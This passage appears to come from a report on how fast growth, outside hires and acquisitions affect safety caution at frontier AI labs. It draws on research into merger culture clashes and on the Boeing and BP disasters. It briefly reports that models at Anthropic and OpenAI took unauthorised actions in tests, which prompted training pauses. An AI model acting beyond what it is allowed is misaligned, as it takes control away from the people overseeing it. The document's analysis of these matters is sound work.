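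*OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner*, an article apparently from the summer of 2026, describes Brockman, a co-founder, as having gained much more power that summer, so power did not simply pass from the founders to the newcomers. Axios reported that the November 2026 dispute over the safety of OpenAI's most capable internal models divided researchers and management. Such a division could put researchers who joined in 2017 and 2025 on one side, and a co-founder and a former Meta executive on the other.

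## What has been reported at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI?

Anthropic has grown about as fast as OpenAI, but its founders still run it. If fast growth by itself made a lab less cautious, the change should be visible at Anthropic too.

Anthropic had about 40 people in April 2022, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street*. Pasricha reported that it later grew from 85 to 300 in one year, apparently 2023. By November 2024 it had about 950, according to Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm, and Amodei then deliberately slowed hiring to maintain quality. He said Anthropic had focused on hiring senior people from top companies and theoretical physicists who learn fast.

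Hiring soon sped up again. Fortune (2026) put the headcount at 2,500 in February 2026, and thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* gives about 5,300 for the end of September, citing the company's prospectus. Fortune's June article repeated the February number, which was probably out of date by then, and some of the year's newcomers must have arrived before the confidential filing. Even if all 950 people from 2024 had stayed, they would have made up only 18% of the staff in September 2026.

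Anthropic's founders have kept their power even as their share of the headcount has shrunk. All seven still work there, and together they own one special share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. Four of them can decide any ordinary issue, as Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* explains. Employees also vote on some special matters, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, according to thezvi. Early employees have probably had more shares to pledge, so this system may give long-serving employees more say.

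Outsiders hold several posts just below the founders. Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) includes Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram, who became chief product officer in 2024, and Rahul Patil, who joined from the payments company Stripe as chief technology officer in October 2025. Patil took over from a founder, Sam McCandlish, and oversees all of engineering. He reports to another founder, Daniela Amodei, who once worked at Stripe as a risk manager. In the earlier worked example, the lasting damage came from a change in what managers wanted. Patil is a new manager for the engineers, but the people above him are the same as before.

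Growth may have made it harder for those people to pass on their norms. Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic’s Amodei grows up on the job*, describes how Dario Amodei discussed his thoughts openly on Slack, trusting employees to keep them confidential, and continued to do so as the company grew. Albergotti argues that Anthropic's size and power now give his words more weight. If Amodei has to write more guardedly, newcomers will learn less from him about when and why Anthropic should wait.

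### Two resignations at Anthropic

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned on 9 February 2026, shortly after the company released its model Claude Opus 4.6. He wrote to colleagues that "the world is in peril". NE Herald's *'World in peril': Anthropic Safeguards head Mrinank Sharma quits* quotes him as blaming "a whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was only one. According to Scripps News, he also suggested that it had become difficult to ensure the organisation's principles really guided its actions.

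The published extracts don't describe a particular compromise or blame newer colleagues, though many commentators concluded that Anthropic had compromised on safety. A week later, *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Amodei had admitted in a podcast interview that the company struggles to balance safety with commercial pressure. Anthropic would face that pressure whoever it hired.

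Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September 2026 is more informative because he had recently worked at two labs. He did research on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of data, and spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his shares there would have vested, although he still had equity in OpenAI.

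He had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety and found its efforts sincere, according to a Wall Street Journal interview relayed in Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. He also told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what it would do later, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He thought colleagues were sometimes too paranoid about OpenAI and China, and that this helped them justify pushing ahead. In his view, no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

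In remarks quoted by TechSpot, Coxon wrote that at OpenAI "many have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understand the stakes well but are "locked in a race to get there first". After four months at Anthropic, he can't have met most of its staff. But if he is right, staff there still share the founders' view of the danger after several years of very fast growth, and that view has not made the company willing to stop.

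A lab that hires people who take the danger seriously will not necessarily get people who favour delaying a release for more testing. Someone can believe that AI might kill everyone and still vote to release a model, because a less careful rival would soon release one anyway.

Two colleagues still at Anthropic supported Coxon in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for keeping superintelligence under control. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the safety work inadequate given the pressure on it, not fake. Hubinger evidently agreed with much of this but decided to stay.

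The other colleague, Samuel Marks, leads a team that studies how to oversee AI systems. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he wrote, in a personal capacity, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This is the closest thing to public evidence of how views differ between groups of staff at Anthropic, but Marks was writing about AI developers in general. Seniority also isn't the same as length of service, since a lab that hires executives from Stripe and Instagram has senior people who are new. Senior staff may also worry more because they see more, in which case today's junior staff will become more worried as they are promoted.

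Some outsiders doubted that the warnings were candid. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Hubinger's post was commonly read as either a public relations blunder or deliberate fear marketing before the company sold its shares. Coxon, at least, gave up money to leave. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also reports his claim that executives and senior researchers who sound measured in the press express fear in private. If he is right, outsiders who rely on official statements would underestimate how worried the leaders are.

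Amodei did not dispute the main charge. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes him as saying, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." It describes the plan he then published as a plan to keep building, and concludes that the disagreement was never about the facts. A four-month recruit, a team leader and the chief executive seem to have held similar views of the danger, but they differed over whether one company should slow down if its rivals don't.

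Anthropic sometimes acted cautiously in 2026. In April it limited access to its model Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of the model's cybersecurity capabilities, and Nolan reports that Anthropic and OpenAI took steps to pause training after their models took unauthorised actions in tests. But thezvi thinks Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in its prospectus. The company was prepared to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within the company, but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. The founders control the company, so they are responsible for that position, however many newcomers agree with it.

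### Two research groups inside Google

Google bought DeepMind, a London research company, in 2014. In April 2023, about five months after ChatGPT appeared, it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, a research group it had built in California, to form Google DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, took charge, and Jeff Dean, a co-founder of Brain, became Google's chief scientist. Almost everyone in the new unit already worked for Google, so the merger gave people new colleagues and managers without a wave of outside hiring.

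Brain's researchers were used to choosing their own projects and publishing freely. In 2017 several of them helped write the paper that introduced the transformer, the design that ChatGPT and its rivals use. DeepMind managed its research more centrally, and its founders had talked about the dangers of AGI since they started the company. A merger under Hassabis might therefore have seemed likely to make the combined unit more careful.

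Staff have mostly described changes to how research gets published. In April 2025 the Financial Times spoke to seven current and former Google DeepMind researchers, who said that tougher vetting had made it harder to publish. The lab held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Former researchers said it was most reluctant to release findings that competitors could use or that made Google's Gemini model look worse than its rivals. A person close to the company replied that the rules spared researchers from working on papers that would never be approved, and that the lab still published hundreds of papers a year.

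Holding back a paper can be a form of caution if the paper would help someone build a weapon, but the researchers gave commercial reasons. A rule that delays unflattering comparisons could even make the lab less safe, because outsiders would learn about a weakness in Gemini later.

At Google, pressure to work faster came from co-founder Sergey Brin, who had been there longer than any of the researchers. In a February 2025 memo to Gemini staff, he recommended a 60-hour week and, according to press reports, complained that the company's products had too many filters. Some Google researchers have also resigned over safety. Axios observes that they left after years of work, when their shares had presumably vested, so money may have influenced the timing.

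It is hard to attribute any of this to the merger. Competition with OpenAI led Google to combine the groups, and it could have produced the same secrecy and long hours if they had stayed separate. The public accounts also don't show whether former Brain and former DeepMind staff disagree about when a model is ready.

### Recruits above incumbents at Meta

In summer 2025, Meta created Superintelligence Labs and put it under Alexandr Wang, who had joined through a deal with his company, Scale AI. Yann LeCun, Meta's longtime head of AI research, had to report to Wang, according to The Decoder's *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (2025). Meta had reportedly offered recruits up to $300 million over four years. The core team worked almost entirely apart from the rest of the company.

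Several people left Meta almost at once. Avi Verma and Ethan Knight each returned to OpenAI after less than a month. Rishabh Agarwal, who had joined Meta in April and then moved to the superintelligence team, left to take on "a different kind of risk". Chaya Nayak, who had led generative AI work at Meta for years, went to OpenAI in the same period. A Meta spokesperson said Knight was the only one of the three recruits who had been on the core team. None of the four publicly cited safety concerns as a reason for leaving. The Decoder speculated that pay gaps between old and new staff caused friction.

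Shengjia Zhao, one of the original developers of ChatGPT, also nearly left, according to four people familiar with the matter. They told the Financial Times that he had threatened to return to OpenAI and had signed the paperwork, and that Meta responded by giving him the title of chief AI scientist. Another Meta spokesperson said Zhao had co-founded the lab and had held a leadership role from the start. The Decoder notes that this doesn't contradict the report.

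The Financial Times also reported tension between Wang and Mark Zuckerberg, who was reportedly demanding faster progress towards superintelligence. Meta called this "manufactured tension without basis in fact". If the report is right, the founder pushed for speed and Wang, a newcomer, resisted some of that pressure, though perhaps only because he thought the timetable was unrealistic.

A larger dispute in 2026 concerned Applied AI, a unit of 6,500 people. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) relays a WIRED report that Meta had drafted elite engineers into the unit to label data, the routine work of marking up examples for a model to learn from. Staff called the unit "the gulag". In June someone interrupted a livestream open to thousands of employees to insult a senior executive, and even Meta's chief technology officer called the reorganisation "atrocious". The engineers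 were objecting to their work and how the company had treated them, so the incident is little evidence of attitudes to risk, though it does show that at least one person at Meta was willing to speak up.

Recruits from more cautious labs may have made Meta more cautious. The best evidence is that Zhao signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 as Meta's chief scientist, according to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*. LeCun thought fears of catastrophe were exaggerated, but the reorganisation gave at least one person who takes the threat seriously authority over research.

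But the statement doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet, so someone can sign it and keep working at the same pace. The recruits are also unlikely to be typical of the labs they came from. OpenAI's most cautious researchers would have had little reason to join a new team that aimed to outpace it. Those who joined may have cared more about pay, computing power or the chance to start afresh. No published account describes a launch that Meta delayed because a recruit from OpenAI or DeepMind asked for more time. The team's isolation would also have limited how far its members' habits spread, at least in the first months.

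### Musk's authority at xAI

By February 2026 half of xAI's founders had left, many of them within a few months. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* gives two explanations. Elon Musk said some departures were part of a restructuring to "improve speed of execution". One former employee told The Verge that many people had become disillusioned with the company's focus on sexual content and the lack of safety standards for its chatbot, Grok. Another said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk had pushed for a less restricted model because he saw safety measures as censorship.

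The account of two unnamed people who have left is weak evidence for a claim about a whole company. They may have exaggerated, and neither is known to have been a founder. However, Grok's output gives their account some support. It had produced sexualised images of children, and Scripps News mentions a backlash over explicit and antisemitic content that appeared shortly after product updates. Tests before release had either missed these problems or failed to prevent the release.

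Musk has replied to criticism of xAI's safety work by saying that safety is everyone's job. That could work if any engineer could delay a release. Without that power, nobody is specifically responsible for asking for more time, and an engineer who does ask depends on the owner's goodwill. The Decoder quotes a remark, apparently from a former employee, that "you survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* had given xAI's published framework 75% for a culture of speaking up. If the former employee is right, the written policy is a poor guide to what happened in practice.

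Staff also had reasons besides safety to leave xAI. Former staff complained that the company was stuck trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic without producing anything fundamentally new. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had merged with xAI that February, and several people used money from the merger to start companies. A founder may have left because of safety concerns, boredom, new wealth or some combination of these.

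Musk ran both xAI and SpaceX, so their merger left the same person in charge, whereas most mergers make staff adapt to a different management's idea of acceptable risk. Colleagues from SpaceX may still have brought their engineering habits with them, but no published account describes this. If xAI is careless, Musk's views explain this better than the arrival of outsiders does.

### Who held authority

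The signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" allow a rough comparison between the labs. The copy that akrolsmir saved in July 2026 shows 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. These make up 1,116 of the 1,134 signatories, which leaves at most 18 from all other companies. One of these was John Schulman of Thinking Machines Lab, so at most 17 were from xAI.

Anthropic's signatories equal about 10% of its September headcount, and OpenAI's equal about 7% of the roughly 4,500 people it had in July. Meta's equal less than 1% of its Applied AI unit alone. Hiring could explain part of the difference, because people worried about AI apply to Anthropic. Leadership's position could also explain part of it. Amodei signed the statement himself, so Anthropic engineers who signed were agreeing with their CEO, while an engineer who signed at xAI might have expected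 to lose their job.

At all four companies, people who had been there from the start kept final authority over the biggest decisions. Anthropic's founders control its votes, Zuckerberg and Musk control their companies, and Hassabis runs Google DeepMind under Google's management. Meta gave newcomers the most power, but Wang still answered to Zuckerberg. None of these cases shows what a frontier lab would do if outside recruits were in charge.

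Researchers can nevertheless influence the people above them, because they are hard to replace. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that the recruiting contest of 2025 gave top scientists enormous leverage over their employers. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives must prioritise safety to keep such people. Researchers also complicated Anthropic's efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. The bidding that drew people to Meta may therefore have made it easier for scientists at every lab to insist on caution if they want to, though the Financial Times reports that Zhao used his leverage to get a better title.

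## Why do cultures clash after acquisitions?

Recruits to Meta's superintelligence team and the company's existing researchers had obvious reasons to quarrel, such as pay and who reported to whom. But people from two organisations can work badly together even when nobody gains from a quarrel, because each group has unspoken ways of doing things and may not realise that outsiders don't share them.

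### The merger experiment

Weber and Camerer tested this in *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure* (2003) with students at Caltech and Carnegie Mellon. Each "firm" was a pair of students with the same 16 pictures of offices. In every round, the experimenters showed one student, the manager, eight of the pictures in a particular order. The manager described them, and the other student, the employee, had to pick the same eight in the same order. The faster they finished, the more both earned. They played 20 rounds and swapped roles after each one.

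The first descriptions were long. One pair first described three people, their clothes and hair, where they sat and the charts on their computers, but after several rounds just said "PowerPoint". Another pair called the same picture "Guy hunching". A third pair named one picture "Uday Rao", after a professor who taught them both. As pairs developed this private shorthand, the average time fell from 249 seconds in the first round to 48 in the twentieth.

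Weber and Camerer then merged the firms in pairs. A manager from one firm kept their old employee, gained an employee from the other firm and described the pictures to both at once for ten more rounds. The average time jumped to 130 seconds. It was 111 seconds over the first five rounds and 61 over the last five, compared with 52 in the five rounds before the merger. Performance got worse at first in all 11 mergers.

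The manager's old employee slowed down too. An old employee who knew which picture "Uday Rao" meant still had to wait while the manager found another way to describe it. In the first round after the merger, the old employees took 114 seconds on average and the new ones took 146. By the fourth round, both took about 80.

Group size doesn't explain the drop, since five groups that had three members from the start were as fast as the pairs. A merged firm saves money by employing three people instead of four, so it could take a third longer than the original firms and still break even. The merged firms broke even from the sixth round on.

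Before the merger, the students guessed how long the merged firm would take on average. They could see both firms' past times, and one of them could win $10 for guessing within three seconds of the actual average. The average guess was 69 seconds, but the actual average was 86. Of the 43 guesses that Weber and Camerer analyzed, 33 were too optimistic.

The students also tended to blame each other. On a nine-point scale of competence, acquired employees gave their old manager 6.7 and their new one 4.8. Existing employees gave their manager 7.3 and the newcomer 6.2, even though they recognized the newcomer had the harder task. In one session, the manager kept describing a picture by its coffee mugs, but the newcomer's old firm had identified it by its cupboard. When the newcomer asked whether there was a cupboard at the back, the manager snapped, "I don't know, just look for the coffee mugs!"

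Something similar could happen at a lab. Suppose an acquired team says its product is "tested", meaning that the team has used it for a week without trouble. The lab's staff take this to mean that the product has passed the safety tests, so they release it. The lab has then taken a risk that nobody intended, and its longer-serving staff may conclude that the newcomers are reckless. Some of the unease about former Meta staff at OpenAI might have started with misunderstandings like this, although no published report describes one.

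The experiment leaves out a lot of what people mean by culture. The students all had the same goal, to finish quickly, whereas people at a lab who argue over an ambiguous safety test may disagree about how much risk to accept. A shared vocabulary would only make that disagreement clearer. Weber and Camerer argue that if two or three people with different names for pictures have trouble, large firms with richer cultures should have more. That seems plausible, but large firms also have months to work out their differences and can hold meetings. A couple of the students asked for a few minutes to talk before the merged rounds began.

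### Four ways for two cultures to meet

The acquired students had to learn the manager's shorthand to earn anything, but a real team may prefer to keep its own ways. In 1988 the management researchers Nahavandi and Malekzadeh modeled mergers using ideas about acculturation, the way immigrants and host societies adapt to each other. In their model, the outcome acquired staff prefer depends on how much they want to keep their own culture and how attractive they find the buyer's.

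Suppose a lab buys a 30-person start-up that makes a coding agent. The start-up releases a new version every Friday and fixes any problems on Monday, while the lab requires a safety review before every release.

| Outcome | Does the team want to keep its own ways? | Is it attracted to the lab's ways? | What happens to the Friday releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assimilation | No | Yes | The team drops them and adopts the lab's reviews |
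| Blending | Yes | Yes | The team accepts the reviews but still works in weekly cycles, and the lab copies its quick way of withdrawing a bad version |
| Separation | Yes | No | They continue without the lab's reviews |
| Deculturation | No | No | The team gives them up but never comes to believe in the reviews |

Nahavandi and Malekzadeh call the second outcome "integration". We call it "blending" because we use "integration" to mean merging a team into the buyer's structure, which can lead to any of these outcomes except separation.

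The buyer has preferences too, which in the model depend on how much cultural variety it tolerates and how closely the acquired business is related to its own. A tolerant buyer prefers blending if the businesses are closely related and separation if they aren't. A buyer that wants everyone to work the same way prefers to assimilate a related business. The model predicts the most stress when the two sides want different outcomes. The coding team could therefore be content at one lab and miserable at another, even if both labs' cultures differ from its own by the same amount.

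A peaceful acquisition isn't necessarily safe. If the lab and the team both prefer separation, they may get on well while unreviewed versions go out every week. A hasty lab could also assimilate a careful team without conflict and lose the team's caution.

Deculturation may be the hardest outcome to spot because the team follows the lab's written policy. The team's engineers fill in the review form, but they have no particular reason to mention an odd result that the form doesn't cover.

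Buyers can influence how well the two cultures combine. Across 50 American and Swedish mergers and acquisitions, the cultures combined best when buyers used introduction programmes, training, visits, retreats and celebrations, which let employees form a joint culture voluntarily. However, the data came from published case studies, and Weber and Camerer point out that people may write more often about extreme successes and failures. People coding the cases may also rate a merger's culture more favourably if they know the merger made money.

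### Evidence from real acquisitions

Acquisitions often disappoint. Weber and Camerer cite research in which acquired businesses' operating income averaged 11.5% of their assets before the takeovers. Afterward, it was about three percentage points lower than it would probably have been without the takeover. Their evidence doesn't show how much of the difference was due to culture.

Culture is easy to blame after a merger fails. LaPlante, for example, attributes the failure of Compaq's merger with Digital Equipment Corporation to a clash between Compaq's habit of getting products to market fast and Digital's long sales cycles. But Glenn Carroll told her that people can make up a story to justify any merger, saying that similar firms will get along or that different ones will complement each other.

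The statistical evidence is also mixed. Stahl and Voigt (2008), in *Do Cultural Differences Matter in Mergers and Acquisitions?*, pooled 46 studies covering 10,710 deals. They found that cultural differences had different and sometimes opposite effects on how well the two workforces came together, whether the firms achieved the hoped-for benefits of combining, and how shareholder value changed. A difference that makes colleagues get on badly might therefore still give the buyer something valuable it lacked.

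The effects of cultural differences depended on the kind of difference and how closely related the two businesses were. They also varied with research design, so studies may disagree partly because researchers measured culture differently. Overall, cultural differences explained little of the variation in how well integration went.

A later meta-analysis, Rottig (2017), examined organisational and national culture separately, combining 189 results from 24 samples that covered 5,496 acquisitions. Differences in organisational culture were consistently associated with worse performance, while differences in national culture had a dual effect. The organisational result is probably more relevant to AI acqui-hires, since many involve two American companies.

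Even a consistent link doesn't prove that cultural differences cause the poor performance. Some researchers measure these differences by asking employees, after the deal, what the two firms used to be like. People who have been through a successful merger may remember the firms as more similar than they were, and people who found a merger unbearable have often left before the survey.

*Dimensions of management style compatibility and cross-border acquisition outcome* (Schoenberg, 2004) examined how differences between buyers' and targets' management styles affected international deals. MBA Depot's *Mergers and Acquisitions*, which appears to summarize the same research, lists six kinds of difference: formality, participation in decisions, attitude to risk, how systematically managers decide, managers' self-reliance, and attitudes to funding and debt. Only differences in attitude to risk measurably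 affected performance.

This fits the idea that a careful lab and a bold start-up will find each other difficult. But testing six unrelated factors, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, gives about a one in four chance that at least one will look important by accident. The managers' attitudes also concerned business risk, and a founder who bet the company on one product may still be very careful about what that product can do to its users.

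### Fast growth and a small target

Carroll and Harrison adapted their simulation of hiring, socialization and turnover to mergers. Simulated employees from two firms, with different scores for cultural fit, joined the same company. Their cultures came together more slowly if the merged firm was growing, and more quickly if it was shrinking or if the buyer was large compared with the firm it had bought.

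Both effects make sense if people learn from those around them. Thirty people who join a firm of 3,000 will mostly work with people who know the buyer's norms, and few of the buyer's staff will need to learn the newcomers' norms. When two firms of similar size merge, each person still has plenty of colleagues who do things the old way. Growth slows the blending of the two cultures because new hires keep arriving who know neither.

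When a fast-growing AI lab buys a small start-up, the start-up's size should therefore make it easy to absorb, but the lab may not have enough experienced staff to absorb it. In the earlier worked example, longer-serving staff made up only 30% of the lab after it tripled in size. An acquired engineer there who asks a colleague whether a strange test result is worth reporting may be asking someone who arrived in the same month.

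The same example shows how this might affect caution. Suppose only 20% of the acquired team initially favours three more weeks of testing, and each year the team's support moves 30% of the way toward the average among its colleagues. In the lab that doesn't grow, where 84% of colleagues favour the extra testing, the team's support reaches 62% after three years. In the lab that triples in the first year, colleagues' support drops to 55% and then recovers to 72%. The team's support there reaches only 50% after three years.

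In both cases the team ends up 22 percentage points less cautious than its colleagues. A survey of how well the team fitted in might therefore find no difference between the two labs, even though the team is less cautious at the lab that grew. These figures are invented, on the assumption that the team is too small to affect its colleagues.

Weber and Camerer suggest another reason growth could cause trouble. People who join when a group's shorthand works well did not see how long it took to develop, so they may underestimate how hard it will be for the next newcomers to learn. The researchers proposed this as a future experiment and did not test it. If they are right, OpenAI in mid-2025 would have been a difficult place to join as a team, because most of its staff were recent hires.

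Carroll and Harrison found that merged firms' cultures recovered more slowly if the workforce was growing or shrinking than if it stayed the same size. A lab that dismissed staff to merge two cultures faster could therefore take longer to regain a strong culture.

Other simulations suggest that headcount may matter less than structure. In *The meso-unit theory of post-merger integration* (2018), the number of separate work units delayed integration more than the number of people did. *Computationally modeling the effect of organizational complexity on post-merger integration* (2009) reports that size was only marginally relevant, while the complexity of the two organisations before the merger affected performance. On this view, one team of 60 would be easier to absorb than six teams of ten, each with its own manager, tools and release schedule.

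According to LaPlante, the strongest influences in Carroll and Harrison's model were selective hiring, socialization by managers, and alienation, in which people who don't fit leave. A lab that wants a whole team can't be very selective about its members, so it depends more on the other two. Relying on alienation is risky for a lab that cares about safety, because the person who leaves may be the one who kept objecting to launches.

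### Integration and autonomy

A buyer may not want an acquired team to become like everyone else, since it usually bought the team for something its own staff couldn't do. *Organizing for Innovation* (Puranam, Singh and Zollo, 2006) examines this problem in acquisitions of small technology firms by large, established ones. The buyer has to coordinate the small firm's work with its own to use the technology, but new managers, procedures and reporting lines can disrupt the exploration that produced it.

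They found that integration made new products less likely from firms that had not launched any before the deal, and from all the firms immediately afterwards, but that these effects faded as the firms' products developed. According to a summary by Penn State Smeal, a business school, immediate integration slows the acquired firm's output at first but improves it in the longer term.

The summary advises against gradual integration. The worst time to move a team from autonomy to integration is when it is doing its most exploratory work, and a slow process is likely to overlap with that period. Buyers would do better to integrate the team immediately or wait until the exploratory work is over.

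How much coordination a team needs depends on what it does. Puranam, Singh and Chaudhuri (2009) found that buyers were more likely to integrate a firm if the two sides' work was closely linked. But if the two sides already shared a lot of knowledge, they could coordinate without such a disruptive reorganisation. This fits the picture experiment, in which merged firms struggled because they lacked a common language. The finding also suggests that a lab could give returning staff, such as Barret Zoph and his two colleagues at OpenAI, more independence than it could give a team of strangers.

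Products built on a lab's models depend on the lab's other work. Suppose the lab has tested a model as a chatbot, and an acquired coding team then lets it edit files and run programs on users' computers. The earlier tests may no longer show whether the product is safe, and the team may not know enough about them to realise this. If the team is completely autonomous, the people who ran the tests may not hear about the change until after the release.

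Integrating an acquired safety research team could reduce caution. A start-up may be good at finding flaws in models partly because it is outside the labs and does not share their assumptions. If the buyer splits the start-up's researchers among existing teams, they may soon trust the same tests as their new colleagues.

### What a lab could do with an acquired team

Of the research described here, Puranam and his co-authors' work on small technology firms comes closest to AI acqui-hires. It supports choosing between early integration and a period of real autonomy. But an acqui-hire often ends the start-up's old product, so the team may begin its most exploratory work just after it arrives. If the lab leaves the team alone until that work is finished, the team may launch its first product there before learning the lab's norms about caution.

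A lab could get around this by letting the team choose its own tools, hours and projects while putting its releases through the same safety review as everyone else's. This seems sensible, but the researchers didn't test it, and they measured new products rather than safety. The lab would also need people with time to explain the review, or the team might comply without believing in it, as in deculturation.

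Labs could ask new teams what they mean by words such as "tested", "ready" and "blocked". The evidence for this comes from students describing pictures, but asking takes little effort. Weber and Camerer also mention a management consultant's advice, untested when they wrote, to give people from both firms a new task to work on together, so that neither group can rely on its old routines. For instance, a lab could have the acquired engineers and its own staff design the tests for a product that is new to both groups.

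The students' merged firms took about a quarter longer than the students had predicted. Such optimism would matter most if a lab had already announced a launch date. Suppose the lab gives its newly combined team 12 weeks to build a product and three more for safety tests. If building takes a quarter longer than planned, it uses all 15 weeks, and the lab must postpone the launch or skip the tests. Nobody knows whether real AI teams would overrun by that much, but a lab could protect the tests by setting the launch date only after the product is built.

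## Have mergers and outside hires changed safety in hazardous industries?

Research on acquisitions mostly measures profits, new products or how well the two workforces get on. Little of it covers accidents, so the evidence here comes from official inquiries and industry histories. People often cite Boeing's merger with McDonnell Douglas and BP's with Amoco as warnings. American nuclear power is a counterexample, because the industry brought in former Navy officers with stricter habits after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

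### Boeing and McDonnell Douglas

Boeing merged with a smaller rival, McDonnell Douglas, in 1997. Harry Stonecipher, who had run McDonnell Douglas, became Boeing's president and chief operating officer. According to a popular account, he and his colleagues taught a company of engineers to put costs first, and this led to the failures of the 737 MAX. Two of these airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

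Both crashes involved MCAS, software that pushed the plane's nose down automatically. Boeing let it rely on a single sensor, so one false reading could set it off repeatedly. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, describes several chances Boeing missed to fix this. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 but never told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. An engineer questioned the reliance on one sensor in 2015, but the design stayed the same.

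The best evidence for blaming the merger is Stonecipher's 2004 remark to the Chicago Tribune that he had meant to change Boeing's culture so that it was "run like a business rather than a great engineering firm". The remark shows his intent, but not whether he succeeded. Current and former employees told the committee that costs and production schedules had slowly come to matter more than safety, which suggests he did. Their accounts are weaker evidence, though, because they contacted the committee after two crashes, when many people were already blaming the merger.

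The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure writes that the merger and the later move of Boeing's headquarters to Chicago were "widely reported" to have shifted the company's priorities. It attributes the link with the crashes to observers and employees, and doesn't itself conclude that the merger caused them. The committee's five main factors, which JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) summarizes, include production pressure, faulty design assumptions and a culture of concealment, but not the merger. But the committee evidently has some sympathy with the popular account, since it returns to Stonecipher's remark in its closing pages.

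Competition with Airbus better explains why Boeing built the MAX at all. In January 2011 James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner business, told staff that he didn't expect to put new engines on the existing 737 and would rather build a new plane. That spring, American Airlines warned Boeing that it was about to buy hundreds of planes from Airbus, which promised up to 15% better fuel efficiency from its updated A320. By August Boeing had announced a 737 with new engines. One analyst estimated the cost at about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design. Any manufacturer might have made the same choice. But competition doesn't fully explain why Boeing kept the single sensor or withheld the pilot's test result.

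Another possible cause is pressure from shareholders. The economist William Lazonick calculated that between 2013 and 2019 Boeing spent $43.1 billion on share buybacks and $17.4 billion on dividends, together about six times the estimated cost of developing a new plane. He argues that this may have left too little for testing. However, many American companies without any managers from McDonnell Douglas also bought back shares in those years. Boeing also had its own financial reasons to cut costs. In autumn 1997, too soon for Stonecipher to have changed much, it halted some assembly lines for several weeks because its factories couldn't keep up with orders, and it made a loss that year.

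Other critics blame outsourcing. Boeing gave suppliers much of the work on its 787 airliner and sold its fuselage plant in Wichita in 2005. Outsourcing may explain some manufacturing faults, but it explains little about MCAS, because Boeing wrote the requirements for that software itself. Not everyone from McDonnell Douglas favoured outsourcing, either. John Hart-Smith, an engineer from that company, warned in a 2001 paper that it would hand Boeing's profits to its suppliers.

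The dates also make it hard to blame particular people. Stonecipher left in 2005, six years before Boeing chose to build the MAX. The chief executive at the time, Jim McNerney, had come from 3M, and his successor, Dennis Muilenburg, had spent his whole career at Boeing. If the managers from McDonnell Douglas were responsible, it was because others at Boeing adopted and kept their priorities. That is possible, since new managers in the earlier worked example changed the views of existing staff within a few years. But nobody seems to have measured Boeing employees' norms before and after the merger.

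The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (2024) doesn't mention the merger or McDonnell Douglas. The panel conducted more than 250 interviews, but it considered only the years since 2009 and had no instructions to investigate the crashes, so the omission isn't evidence against the popular account.

The panel's most relevant findings concern human factors, the study of how people use machines. It found that Boeing's specialists set the industry standard when the company developed the 757 and 767, before the merger, but later lost influence because Boeing reorganised, decentralised, cut staff and moved its headquarters. The move came four years after the merger, but Phil Condit, the chief executive who oversaw it, had joined Boeing as an engineer in the 1960s.

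### BP, Amoco and Texas City

BP took charge when it merged with Amoco at the end of 1998, and the merger gave it a refinery in Texas City. An explosion there on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). Everyone who died was in or near trailers close to a drum that vented flammable liquid and vapour into the open air.

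CBS News reports that BP ordered a 25% cut in its refineries' fixed spending soon after its merger with Amoco. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that executives had made major cuts without assessing their effect on safety at Texas City, according to Process Engineering's *Cost cutting BP bosses blamed for Texas City disaster* (2007). But the board also blamed "cost-cutting in the 1990s by Amoco and then BP" for leaving the refinery vulnerable to a catastrophe. If so, the plant was already underfunded when BP took it over, and BP cut its funding further.

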